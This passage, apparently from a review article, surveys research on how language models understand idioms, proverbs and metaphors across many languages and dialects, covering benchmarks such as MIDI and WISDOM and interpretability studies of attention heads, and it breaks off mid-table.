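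The completion rates also don't show which model memorised the most. Aya-Expanse had the highest rate in four languages, including 37% in Korean, but its test was easier than the one for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. For Aya-Expanse and Qwen2.5, Kim and colleagues counted an idiom as memorised if the start of the missing word was among the model's five most likely continuations. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had to produce it in at least one of five attempts.

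### What helps when recall is weak

If models infer an idiom's meaning from its words, they should do better on idioms with high compositionality. To check this, Kim and colleagues showed each model the idioms with their correct meanings and asked it to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the meaning could be inferred from the words. In every language, each model gave higher average ratings to the idioms it had understood. GPT-4o's ratings in English averaged 2.69 for idioms it got right and 2.09 for those it got wrong, and in Korean they averaged 1.95 and 1.63. Aya-Expanse's two averages in Turkish were almost equal, at 3.12 and 3.07.

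The weakness of this evidence is that each model rated the transparency of idioms for its own test. Native speakers often find a familiar idiom more transparent than an outsider would, and a model's ratings might reflect familiarity in the same way. Ratings from people who had never heard the idioms would be a better check.

Context made a larger difference. Kim and colleagues repeated the questions with an example sentence added for idioms whose dictionary entries included one, which excluded Arabic. GPT-4o improved from 76% to 92% in Korean and from 71% to 91% in Turkish, but only from 92% to 95% in English. Qwen2.5 improved from 37% to 69% in Turkish. Context therefore helped most in the languages where the models had been weakest, as one would expect if it let them infer meanings they couldn't recall. However, dictionary examples may be unusually helpful because they are meant to illustrate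 the meaning, and users who ask about a saying may provide no context at all.

*Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) tested how well models interpret and translate figurative expressions in Morocco's everyday Arabic. Context and worked examples improved the results of only some models, and even the stronger models translated some expressions literally.

The effects of step-by-step reasoning were less consistent. When Kim and colleagues told Qwen2.5 to think step by step in the language of the question, it improved in Korean and Turkish but got worse in the other four languages. Reasoning in English worked better than reasoning in the idiom's own language in every language except Chinese. But with similes, Khoshtab and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash did better in Persian, Sundanese and Javanese when it explained itself in those languages. Their explanation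 is that reasoning in English can distort culturally specific concepts.

QwQ-32B, a version of Qwen2.5 trained to reason, beat all the other Qwen setups in all six languages when it was allowed to reason at length. With its reasoning switched off, it did worse than the ordinary Qwen2.5. Kim and colleagues suggest that training for mathematics and code may have made the model lose some of its other knowledge. If so, QwQ's reasoning more than made up for the loss. This is one pair of models from a single company, but most leading models now reason before they answer, so these older scores may be a poor guide to how well they do.

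### Sayings that don't exist

A language model has no established meaning to recall for an invented saying. In April 2025, people noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the automatic summaries above its search results, explained made-up phrases as if they were real idioms. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* gives the example of "You can't lick a badger twice", which the summary explained as meaning that nobody can trick the same person a second time. The software developer Simon Willison made up "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and got an explanation that harmless creatures cannot stop large, destructive events.

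Neither explanation is bad. Someone who heard a friend say the line about the badger might well interpret it the same way. The mistake was to present a guess as the established meaning, which could mislead a language learner or someone who had misremembered a real proverb.

*FFE-Hallu* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured how often models accept invented sayings as real. The researchers used 200 fake Persian idioms and proverbs, and native speakers checked that none were in use. Some were real sayings with a word changed or the meaning reversed. For example, "A wise enemy is better than a foolish friend" became praise for the foolish friend. GPT-4o wrote others from scratch, imitating the structure of Persian proverbs or using typical cultural references. The researchers asked each model twice about each saying, once whether it was real and once whether it was fake.

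On average across the two questions, GPT-4.1 accepted 14.5% of the fake sayings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62% and Gemma 3 27B 83%. The wording of the question mattered a lot for some models. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 63% of the fakes with one question and 3.5% with the other, so its answers can hardly have reflected a stable memory of which sayings exist. This part of the test also included no genuine sayings, so a model that rejected everything would have got a perfect score. A low acceptance rate could therefore come from good knowledge of Persian or from a general tendency to reject sayings.

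When a dialogue agent doesn't recognise a phrase, it should offer its best reading and mention that it doesn't know the phrase. Refusing to interpret it would be less useful, because families and friends make up sayings all the time.

### Novel metaphors

A novel metaphor can't be recalled either, but unlike a fake proverb, it is valid language. Such metaphors are rare in ordinary English. In the collection that *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) uses, only 353 of 15,155 metaphorical words were classed as novel based on people's ratings, and in conversation only 25 of 1,774. The study also tested whether surprisal, a measure of how unlikely a word is according to a language model, could replace human ratings of novelty. The two were only moderately correlated, so researchers can't rely on surprisal alone to identify metaphors that people would find new.

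The best-known multilingual test is in *Multi-lingual and Multi-cultural Figurative Language Understanding* (Kabra, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They first tried translating an English dataset by machine, but 40 percent of a sample was mistranslated into Hindi, and other sentences no longer made sense in the new culture. For example, "as classic as pancakes for breakfast" means "very classic" in the United States but would suggest the opposite in Japan.

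MABL (Metaphors Across Borders and Languages) contains 6,366 expressions in Hindi, Indonesian, Javanese, Kannada, Sundanese, Swahili and Yoruba, written by native speakers who were asked to create new ones. They wrote the expressions in pairs that begin with the same words but have different meanings, and the model chooses between two literal interpretations. Some of the expressions are not new, such as the familiar comparison "The house is like a palace", and many of the others are simple similes.

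One Kannada speaker wrote that some food was "as sweet as neem". Neem is a bitter medicinal plant, so anyone who knows it will see that the food isn't sweet. A model can work this out without having seen the sentence before, but it needs to know how neem tastes. Inference therefore still relies on recalled knowledge of the things a sentence mentions, and that knowledge varies greatly from place to place. When Kabra and colleagues listed the things people used for comparison in the seven languages and English, only six appeared in all of them: the sky, ants, the ocean, fire, the sun and the day.

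The models of the time did poorly. GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) scored 75% on a similar English test and 64% in Indonesian, but between 50% and 55% in the other six languages, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Kabra and colleagues translated the questions into English to find out how much of the problem was the language and how much was the culture. They attributed any improvement to the language, and called the remaining difference from the English test "concept shift". XLM-R, an older multilingual model, scored 58% on the Kannada questions and 64% on their translations. It had scored 81.5% on the English test, so the concept shift was nearly 18 points. Translating the Swahili questions raised its score from 58% to 75%, so most of the difficulty was the language. The Swahili expressions also had the most in common with the English ones, including many references to nature and Christianity.

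These estimates of concept shift are probably too high, because they include the translator's mistakes. XLM-R answered 15.5% of the questions correctly in the original language but incorrectly in translation. Oddly, it scored 62% on the questions that native speakers had marked as requiring cultural knowledge, barely below its 64% overall. People may not notice how much of their own common sense is cultural, so the unmarked questions may require cultural knowledge too.

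Khoshtab and colleagues later tested newer models on 200 similes in each of seven MABL languages, including English but not Yoruba. Indonesian is also in MAPS, so scores on its proverbs and similes can be compared. Qwen2-7B, a small model, scored 85% on the proverbs but only 59% on the similes, while Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 90% and 91%. Qwen2-7B may have relied on having seen the proverbs before, although the conversations in MAPS also made the proverbs easier. Even Gemini scored only 59% on the Kannada similes. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o mini's score from 61% to 78% in Javanese and from 59% to 77% in Sundanese.

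Older evidence suggests that a strong model can handle difficult metaphors. *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (2023) gave GPT-4 metaphors from Serbian poetry, translated into English. Judges who didn't know that an AI was involved rated its interpretations highly. Using translated Serbian poems made it less likely that GPT-4 had already seen explanations of the metaphors, but the test didn't measure how well GPT-4 reads Serbian.

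Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, are more sceptical. They tested seven open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, on pairs of English sentences from five datasets, asking whether the second sentence followed from the first. If someone "devoured" a novel, for example, it follows that they read it eagerly. The researchers then had another model rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally, and repeated the test.

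The larger models mostly did worse on the literal versions than on the metaphors, which suggests that metaphor was not the difficulty. Qwen2.5-72B, reasoning step by step, averaged 92% on the metaphors and 86% on the literal versions. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri attribute this to how researchers built most of the datasets, by replacing one metaphorical word in a sentence with a literal one. The two sentences share nearly all their words, so a model can score well by noticing the overlap. A full paraphrase removes that clue. In the one dataset that used naturally occurring text, Qwen2.5-72B scored less than two points lower on the literal versions.

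Their conclusion that success depends more on such surface features than on metaphor is reasonable for these datasets. But some of the drop may be due to scoring errors, because the researchers kept the original answers for the rewritten sentences. Whenever the rewriting model changed the meaning, a correct answer could count as wrong. The experiment also covers only English, where models have the most to recall. A test in Kannada or Sundanese that used new metaphors, natural sentences and little shared wording would measure inference much better.

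## Choosing between the literal and the figurative reading

The Japanese phrase *agura o kaku* literally means to sit cross-legged, and figuratively means to grow complacent and stop making an effort. In one short dialogue, someone's legs have gone numb from kneeling for a long time, a friend suggests a break, and the person says they will sit cross-legged from now on. In another, a shop owner boasts that her customers will never leave her, and her son warns her not to sit cross-legged. A Japanese speaker easily understands both. A language model that has memorised the idiom may still misread one of them, because it also has to infer from the numb legs that the first use is literal and from the boast that the second is figurative.

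### The same words in both meanings

Many early tests made this choice too easy. Their literal examples often changed the wording of the idiom, as in "He kicked the tin bucket angrily", so a model could spot them by the extra word without considering the context. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024), in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*, removed this clue by using each of 402 English idioms in the same form in literal and figurative sentences. "Against the grain", for example, appears both in advice to carpenters about sanding wood and in a sentence about someone who has given in out of duty. The models had to label each use as literal or figurative. GPT-4 wrote the literal sentences, and annotators trained in linguistics removed any that still carried the figurative meaning.

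Older and smaller models were strongly biased towards the figurative reading. Llama 2 70B labelled every figurative sentence correctly for 93% of the idioms, but labelled every literal sentence correctly for only 25%. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 83% and 44%. The largest models showed almost none of this bias. GPT-4o scored 69% and 71%, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 79% and 80%.

Mi and colleagues counted the idioms for which a model labelled every sentence correctly, both literal and figurative. Llama 3.1 405B did so for 60% of idioms and GPT-4o for 49%, which the researchers take as a sign that models rely on shortcuts. But the test has about five sentences per idiom, and Llama 3.1 labelled 88% of sentences correctly. If its errors were random, it would get all five right for about 53% of idioms (0.88^5). Its actual score is slightly higher, so the 60% mostly reflects its error rate on individual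 sentences.

In *IdiomX A Multilingual Benchmark for Idiom Understanding, Retrieval, and Interpretation* (2026), RoBERTa, a smaller classifier trained for this kind of task, also mistook literal uses for figurative ones more often than the reverse, but only slightly.

Asking a model to label a phrase as literal or figurative also indicates that both readings are possible. Users of a dialogue agent use the phrase without that cue and expect the agent to interpret it as they intended.

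### Eighteen languages, two kinds of context

The dialogue about numb legs comes from MIDI, a dataset that Saeed Almheiri, Bilal Elbouardi and colleagues present in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*. MIDI contains 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects, which the researchers group by how much digital text and institutional support each has.

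- High-resource: Chinese, Japanese and Russian.
- Medium-resource: Indonesian, Vietnamese and the Arabic of the United Arab Emirates.
- Low-resource: Javanese, Persian, Kannada, Telugu, Tamil, Minangkabau, Sundanese, Kazakh, Yoruba, and the Arabic of Syria, Egypt and Morocco.

Native speakers collected the idioms. For each one, they wrote a sentence that uses it figuratively and, if the words also made sense literally, another that uses it literally. Each sentence is paired with a short dialogue that ends with the idiom. A model drafted the dialogues, and native speakers revised them. There are 8,378 contexts in total.

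The model reads a context and chooses the phrase's meaning from four options: the figurative meaning, the literal meaning, and a distractor of each kind. For example, the Vietnamese idiom "catch fish with both hands" means greedily wanting several things at once, and in one dialogue it describes a boy who is courting two classmates. The other options are catching two fish at the same time, having a talent for catching fish with both hands, and being a hard worker who does many jobs at once. Guessing would score 25%.

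Almheiri and colleagues tested two proprietary models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and seven open-weight models, with no worked examples in the prompt. These are the scores of the five that did best overall.

| Model | High-resource: figurative | High-resource: literal | Medium: figurative | Medium: literal | Low: figurative | Low: literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 40% | 99% | 72% | 95% | 53% |
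| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 35% | 97% | 77% | 87% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97% | 44% | 96% | 72% | 76% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 42% | 78% | 59% | 71% | 45% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 79% | 67% | 58% | 81% | 36% | 60% |

In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly interpreted nearly every figurative use but only 40% of the literal ones. GPT-5.2 correctly interpreted 35% of the literal uses. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

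Oddly, the two proprietary models did worse on literal uses in these three languages than in the low-resource ones. Models may have more trouble reading a phrase literally if they have often seen it used figuratively. The test sentences could also explain the difference. Nearly half of the high-resource idioms with a literal use are Chinese, and the literal Chinese sentences average 48 characters, compared with 26 for the figurative ones. In most of the other languages, the two kinds are of similar length. The writers may have needed the extra words to force a literal meaning on phrases that people rarely use literally. Such contrived sentences could be hard for people too, but the comparison with native speakers left out Chinese.

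Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 scored 90% on sentences in the medium-resource languages and only 65% on those in the high-resource ones. Almheiri and colleagues suggest that the medium-resource training text may be cleaner, or that the questions are more often about figurative uses. None of the Vietnamese idioms in MIDI has a literal use, and only about half of the Indonesian ones do. This must explain some of the gap, but not all of it, since GPT-5.2 also did far better on literal uses in the medium-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. The share of idioms with a literal use varies in other languages too, from all of them in Chinese and Kannada to a third in Yoruba, and the researchers advise against using MIDI for close comparisons between individual languages.

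### What a dialogue adds

The nine models were more accurate on dialogues than on single sentences, averaging 59% compared with 54%. The gain was largest in the low-resource languages, where GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 77% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 70% to 78%. The obvious reason is that a dialogue has established its subject by the time the idiom appears. If two people have been discussing numb legs, for example, a mention of sitting cross-legged is probably literal.

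However, some of the gain may come from how the researchers made the test. They wrote the answer options while revising the dialogues and then reused those options for the sentences. An idiom can have more than one literal meaning, so the literal option may not quite fit what the sentence describes. Almheiri and colleagues mention this problem particularly for Japanese, and the native speakers' scores support this. Japanese speakers answered every dialogue question in their sample correctly but only 78% of the sentence questions.

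Across the nine languages in that comparison, people scored 92% on sentences and 96% on dialogues. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76% and 85% on the same questions. The model gained more from dialogue than people did, which suggests that the extra context does help, though by less than the raw scores imply.

### Native speakers on the same questions

Native speakers answered the questions for a random tenth of the idioms in nine languages and averaged 94%. The best proprietary model in each language averaged 81%, and the best open model 72%. Picking the best model separately for each language slightly overstates the models' performance, since no single model did that well in every language. People still scored higher in eight of the languages. In the ninth, Vietnamese, the questions involve no literal uses, and both people and models scored 100%.

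Separating the two kinds of use shows where the models fell behind.

| | Figurative uses | Literal uses |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 97% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 59% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly as good as a native speaker on figurative uses but 30 points behind on literal ones. The gap was widest in Russian, where people understood 98% of the literal uses and Gemini 30%, although both got all the figurative ones right.

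The samples have only about ten idioms in most languages, so the figure for any one language could easily be several points off. In Moroccan Arabic, for example, the best proprietary models scored 62% on the sample but 70% on the full set. The overall pattern is more reliable. People did better than Gemini on literal uses in seven of the eight languages that have them, and equally well in the eighth, Minangkabau.

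### Knowing the idiom is not enough

A model could fail these questions because it doesn't know the idiom, or because it knows the idiom but still picks the wrong meaning. To separate these causes, Almheiri and colleagues ran two more tests with the same four options.

In the memorisation test, models had to identify the figurative meaning without context. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95% right, GPT-5.2 89% and Gemma 3 79%. The two proprietary models had evidently learned most of the idioms, even in the low-resource languages, where they scored 93% and 84%. Several open models had learned far fewer; Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored 51%.

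The reasoning test restored the context and added the idiom's meaning in English. Scores rose to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for GPT-5.2, 94% for Gemma 3 and 85% for Llama 3.3. The test requires little reasoning, because the model only has to match an English definition to the right option in another language. Still, the result is encouraging for systems that look up definitions before replying.

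Both tests cover only figurative meanings, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The tests therefore don't measure whether a model can set aside a figurative meaning it has learned when a phrase is used literally.

### The pull of the figurative meaning

A third test gave models an idiom without context and had them choose between its figurative and literal meanings. Both answers are correct, so the choice shows which reading the model defaults to.

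| Model | Chose the figurative meaning without context | Accuracy on figurative uses | Accuracy on literal uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7% | 96.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.7% | 84.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.4% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.1% | 76.3% | 45.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 43.1% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 48.9% | 50.8% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama 70B version) | 47.5% | 48.0% | 38.8% |

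The other two models, both versions of Qwen3, scored close to chance on the main test, so their preferences reveal little.

A strong default raises one score and lowers the other for a simple reason. A model that ignored the context and always chose the figurative meaning would get 100% on figurative uses and 0% on literal ones. Real models fall somewhere between this and perfect understanding. Suppose that a model lets the context decide in a share c of cases, and otherwise falls back on the figurative meaning with probability b. Then

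figurative accuracy = c + (1 − c) × b

literal accuracy = c + (1 − c) × (1 − b)

Increasing b, the strength of the default, raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount. Only better use of context, a higher c, can raise both. Adding the two equations gives c = figurative accuracy + literal accuracy − 1. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, c is 0.964 + 0.508 − 1, or about 0.47. That makes b about 0.93, close to the 90% in the test without context. For GPT-5.2, c is about 0.44 and b about 0.84.

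The calculation is rough because it ignores the distractors and treats the idioms with and without a literal use as equally difficult. But it suggests that in more than half of the cases, both models answered as they would have with no context.

Almheiri and colleagues conclude that too strong a figurative bias harms literal understanding. This explains the gap between a model's figurative and literal scores well, but it is much less useful for predicting which model will do best on literal uses. The three models with the strongest bias ranked second, third and fourth of the nine on literal uses, because they were better at the test in general.

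Mixtral scored highest on literal uses and had almost no default reading. The researchers attribute this to its greater sensitivity to contexts that signal a literal meaning. That is plausible for the high-resource languages, where it scored 79% on figurative uses and 67% on literal ones, the best combination of any model. In the low-resource languages, however, it interpreted only 36% of the figurative uses correctly. A model that hasn't learned an idiom can usually only read the words literally, so gaps in its knowledge of idioms probably raised its literal score there.

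Preferring the figurative meaning is sensible when the context gives no other evidence, because people mostly use idioms figuratively. The preference causes more errors on MIDI than it would in ordinary conversation, since almost half of MIDI's contexts are literal. If only one use in ten were literal, a model with Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on figurative and literal contexts would be right about 92% of the time. Its errors would mainly affect people who meant their words literally, such as somebody asking how to sit when their legs are numb.

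### Speakers who mean both

Some speakers want the listener to keep both meanings in mind. Pagliai, in *(Don’t) Take This Literally*, uses the Italian idiom "make water from all sides", which describes something that leaks everywhere or, figuratively, a plan that is falling apart. In one dialogue a bathroom pipe has burst, and in another an idea for a doctoral project isn't working. Both speakers get the same advice, to have large buckets ready. The owner of the bathroom can follow it, but the doctoral student has to see that the friend is talking about the project and joking about the leak.

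Pagliai asked GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini to rate how acceptable such replies were from 1 to 7, and compared their ratings for 16 idioms with those of 42 people. The rank correlation between the models' ratings and people's was 0.62 to 0.73 for the literal situations and 0.44 to 0.62 for the jokes (1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none). People's ratings of the jokes depended a good deal on the idiom, particularly on how plausible and transparent its literal meaning was. The models' ratings of the jokes depended on this less, or not at all.

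Pagliai found the models too ready to accept a literal continuation in the literal situations, which seems to contradict the figurative bias in MIDI, but the two tasks differ. The mention of buckets in the reply already makes the literal meaning explicit, and judging that a reply sounds acceptable is easier than working out what the speaker meant. With only 16 idioms and two small models, the study can't show which tendency is more common.

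### How a network handles two readings at once

Researchers can trace the default reading to mechanisms inside some models. Each layer of a model revises the numbers that represent each word, and small components in the layer, called attention heads, carry information from one word to another.

In the *Tug-of-war* experiments, Oh and colleagues located the recall of figurative meanings in the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B. They also examined what happens to the literal meaning, using 245 English idioms that people had rated as plausible when taken literally.

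1. They put each idiom in an unfinished sentence that could go either way, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so".
2. They used a larger model to find 20 next words that suit the figurative reading and 20 that suit the literal one. To do this, they compared its continuations of "He would die because he was so" with those of "He would kick the container because he was so".
3. They added up the probabilities that the model under study gave to each set of words. Call the totals F for figurative and L for literal.
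4. They disabled one attention head at a time at the words of the idiom, and measured F and L again. The effect of a head is the change, ΔF = F(after) − F(before), and likewise for ΔL.

If disabling a head lowers F and raises L, that head normally favours the figurative reading. Oh et al. picked out the 20 heads that did this most strongly and consistently, and 18 of them were in the first four layers.

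In the reverse experiment, they copied the outputs of these heads and other early components from a run on "kick the bucket" into a run on "kick the container". The probability of figurative continuations such as "old" rose by 0.17 on average, and that of literal ones such as "angry" fell by 0.29. Copying the outputs of randomly chosen components changed either probability by less than 0.01. The effect varied widely between idioms, but it is good evidence that these components help produce the figurative reading rather than merely being active at the same time.

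The model keeps both the literal and the figurative reading available until it predicts the next word. From the middle layers onwards, the figurative reading passes mainly through the word that follows the idiom ("because" in the example), while a more direct route from the idiom to the final prediction carries mostly the literal one. Replacing the literal information on the direct route with figurative information lowered L by up to 0.25 and raised F by up to 0.20. The opposite replacement changed each figure by at most 0.10.

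Context affects the process from the start. Oh and colleagues placed a sentence before the idiom that pointed either to death ("His breath rattled after every step") or to a real kick ("The vending machine ate his coins"). Disabling components in the early layers lowered F by as much as 0.62 after the first type of sentence and by up to 0.33 after the second. So the model retrieves the figurative meaning even when the context favours the literal one, though less strongly. Attention in roughly the fourth to eighth layers then brings in the surrounding words and shifts the model towards the literal reading.

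That sequence would fit the errors in MIDI, because the model would settle on the early, automatic figurative meaning whenever the later correction was too weak. But Oh and colleagues analysed only cases in which the context had moved the probabilities in the right direction, so their experiment leaves open why a model fails. They also found the main patterns in Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, but tested only in English. They acknowledge that disabling components can put a network into states that never occur in normal use.

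### Heads that respond to many idioms

In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Andrew Gomes tested Gemma 2 2B on eight common English idioms. He compared "That was a piece of cake" with near-copies such as "That was a slice of cake", which has almost the same literal meaning but isn't an idiom. At each layer, he measured how similar the model's representation of each sentence was to its representation of "That was easy". By layer 4 (counting from zero), the similarity was about 0.6 for the idiom and below 0.45 for the near-copies.

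To find the parts responsible, Gomes replaced connections in the network one by one with their values from a near-copy and recorded which replacements noticeably weakened or strengthened the resemblance to "That was easy". Information moved between the words of an idiom mostly in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5. Nearly all of this processing happened at the idiom's last word, which makes sense because "a piece of" can continue in many ways before "cake" appears.

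A few attention heads recurred across idioms, and Gomes calls them "Idiom Heads". One head in layer 2 mattered for six of the eight idioms, including "kicked the bucket", "hit the sack" and "under the weather". Gomes found no general mark of an idiom that such heads might detect. A head compares a pattern from each of two words and links the words more strongly when the match score is higher. In the layer 2 head, "bucket" matched "kicked" at 72 and "boat" matched "missed" at 70, but "bucket" matched "missed" at only 10, so each idiom has its own pattern even when it shares a head with others. Early processing also made the words of an idiom more receptive to one another in later layers, an effect Gomes calls "augmented reception".

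These findings don't show how Gemma chooses between readings in context, because Gomes didn't test sentences in which somebody literally kicks a bucket. Eight idioms in one language are also a small sample to generalize from.

Findings about how particular layers handle idioms may not apply to other models. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) tested how easily a simple classifier could tell idiomatic from ordinary sentences using each layer's activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, the difference was faint in the early layers and clear from the middle onwards, whereas in Gemma 3 1B it was clearest at the beginning and then faded. These results don't contradict the experiments with disabled heads, because a classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use.

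### Steering a model between memory and reasoning

In activation steering, researchers try to find the numbers inside a network that correspond to recalling a meaning or reasoning about it, then change those numbers. Almheiri and colleagues tried this on MIDI with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, in all 18 languages.

They first collected prompts that call for reasoning and prompts that call for memory. At a given layer, let h be the list of numbers that represents the end of a prompt. The steering direction r is the average of h over the reasoning prompts minus its average over the memory prompts:

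r = mean(h, reasoning prompts) − mean(h, memory prompts)

While the model answers a question, the researchers add a small multiple of r to the numbers at that layer:

h ← h + αr

One set of directions came from MIDI's own prompts and another from MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Setting α to 0.1 pushes the model towards reasoning, and setting it to −0.1 pushes it towards memory.

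The gains averaged between 0.36 and 0.78 percentage points across languages and tasks. The largest group average was 1.26 points, for Qwen3 in the low-resource languages. Directions from MMLU-Pro worked about as well as those from MIDI. The researchers take this as a sign that the same internal mechanism balances memory and reasoning in both tests.

Even these small gains may be due to luck. The researchers tried steering at every other layer from layer 3 upwards and reported the best layer separately for each language and task. The best of fifteen or more attempts will often beat the original score by chance, especially when a language has so few questions that one extra correct answer raises accuracy by half a point or more. Steering at the worst layers lowered accuracy by 0.88 points on average, and by 6.67 in one case.

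Pushing the model in opposite directions helped by similar amounts, which is also suspicious. Almheiri and colleagues argue that memory supplies the possible meanings and reasoning chooses among them, so strengthening either can help. That may be true, but picking the best layer each time would produce the same pattern even if neither push did anything useful.

The starting scores are another reason for doubt. Before any steering, Qwen3 4B scored 62% on high-resource sentences in this experiment, compared with 31% in the main test. Whatever caused that difference had a far larger effect than steering did. The reported gains also combine literal and figurative uses, so they don't show whether steering made either model better at recognising literal uses, such as when someone is actually sitting cross-legged.

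## How understanding varies across languages, dialects and regions

There is a lot of variation within MIDI's three language groups. MIDI classes both Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic as low-resource, but people across the Arab world watch Egyptian films and television, so a model's training data probably contains far more Egyptian sayings than Moroccan ones. Larger comparisons now score dialects separately and show that a model can handle the best-known form of a language but still do badly with sayings from a particular country or region.

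### Proverbs from 30 languages and dialects

*WISDOM* (Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) collects 39,838 proverbs in 12 languages and 18 varieties of Arabic. For each proverb, native speakers wrote or checked an English explanation that states the lesson without repeating the image. One part of the collection links proverbs that teach the same lesson in different languages. The other, WISDOMBASE, has two tasks. In the first, a model receives a proverb and the name of its language and writes one English sentence explaining what the proverb means and how people use it. In the second, the model assigns the proverb to one of 20 categories, such as "Luck & Chance" or "Power, Justice & Governance".

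The researchers gave seven models 100 proverbs from each of 31 subsets (the 30 varieties and a mixed collection from the Arabian Peninsula). Native speakers then rated the models' explanations of 310 of these proverbs from 1 (unusable) to 5 (flawless). In the table, 0 is the lowest rating and 1 is the highest.

| Model | Explanation (human rating) | Classification (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 35% |
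| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.64 | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.55 | 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.24 | 10% |

Gemini 3 Flash's score corresponds to an average rating of about 4.1 out of 5, and Qwen3's to about 2.3. All the classification scores look poor, but the categories overlap so much that people disagree about them too. When second annotators classified samples from nine of the varieties, they chose the same category as the first annotators only 56% of the time.

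The ratings also varied widely by region.

| Region | Average rating | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and the United States | 0.67 | Italian, 0.77 | Luxembourgish, 0.43 |
| Classical and Modern Standard Arabic | 0.62 | Modern Standard, 0.63 | Classical, 0.62 |
| Levant | 0.46 | Jordanian, 0.50 | Palestinian, 0.38 |
| Arabian Peninsula | 0.42 | Omani, 0.54 | Emirati, 0.27 |
| North Africa | 0.41 | Egyptian, 0.65 | Mauritanian, 0.22 |
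| South and East Asia | 0.31 | Mandarin, 0.67 | Kashmiri, 0.10 |

Hindi scored 0.17, almost as low as Kashmiri. Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that Arabs learn at school and use in most writing, scored much higher than all the dialects they speak at home except Egyptian, which scored slightly higher still.

These regional figures average all seven models, including the three small, weak ones. (The 31 subsets and the seven models both average 0.50, as expected if both come from the same ratings.) The figures are therefore little direct evidence about Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.4, but they do limit how high the four larger models could have scored on average. Even if the three small models had scored zero in Hindi, the larger four could have averaged no more than 0.29, far below their overall average of 0.67. The same calculation gives at most 0.18 for Kashmiri and 0.39 for Mauritanian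 Arabic. For Luxembourgish the limit is 0.75, so the larger models may have explained its proverbs as well as any others.

Each variety's score is based on only about ten proverbs (310 across 31 subsets), so a single proverb can move it by up to 0.1. Each variety also had its own raters, and some groups may have been stricter than others. The difference between Omani and Saudi Arabic (0.54 and 0.51) is therefore too small to interpret. The lowest scores, for Kashmiri, Hindi and Luxembourgish, are less likely to be due to chance, because these varieties also scored lowest in an automatic comparison with the reference explanations, which used all 100 proverbs per variety.

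The Hindi score is still hard to believe. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and a great deal of text online, yet the models put only 6% of its proverbs in the right category, and guessing among the 20 categories would give 5%. One possible reason is a fault in the data, such as explanations attached to the wrong proverbs. That would lower every score, because the human raters also saw the reference explanation. The Hindi and Kashmiri subsets each contain exactly 747 proverbs, which may be a coincidence.

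Results for Nepali, which is related to Hindi but has much less text, add to the doubt. *Probing the Limits of Multilingual Language Understanding* (Thapa, Rauniyar and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRONE, a dataset of 2,830 Nepali proverbs, and tested whether models could choose each proverb's meaning from four options. GPT-4o, which is older than any of the larger models in WISDOM, chose correctly 75% of the time with instructions in Nepali and 81% with instructions in English. With a few worked examples, it reached 88% and 86%, respectively. Native speakers scored 95%.

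Choosing a meaning is easier than writing one, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. But it would be odd if models understood most Nepali proverbs and almost no Hindi ones, especially since many of the references are shared. Thapa and colleagues give the proverb "If Shankar is helpful, then what is there to fear?", in which Shankar is the Hindu god Shiva. A model that took Shankar for an ordinary man's name would misread a statement of religious faith as advice about having useful friends.

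### Two kinds of French

Comparisons between languages always mix several differences, some of which are removed by comparing two forms of one language. In *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap*, Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025) tested 111 models on 4,633 expressions from Quebec and 4,938 from metropolitan French, the French of France. In Quebec, "attache ta tuque avec de la broche" (fasten your woolly hat with wire) means to brace yourself for what is coming. The metropolitan equivalent is "attache ta ceinture" (fasten your seat belt).

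The models chose each expression's meaning from ten options, without context. GPT-4o mini wrote the wrong options, and the researchers discarded any that were too close to the real definition. Of the 111 models, 73 (66%) did significantly worse on the Quebec expressions than on the others, 28 showed no significant difference, and 10 did significantly better. Almost all of those 10 scored below 20% on the Quebec expressions and even lower on the others, so they had not really learned either kind.

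| Model | Metropolitan French | Quebec French |
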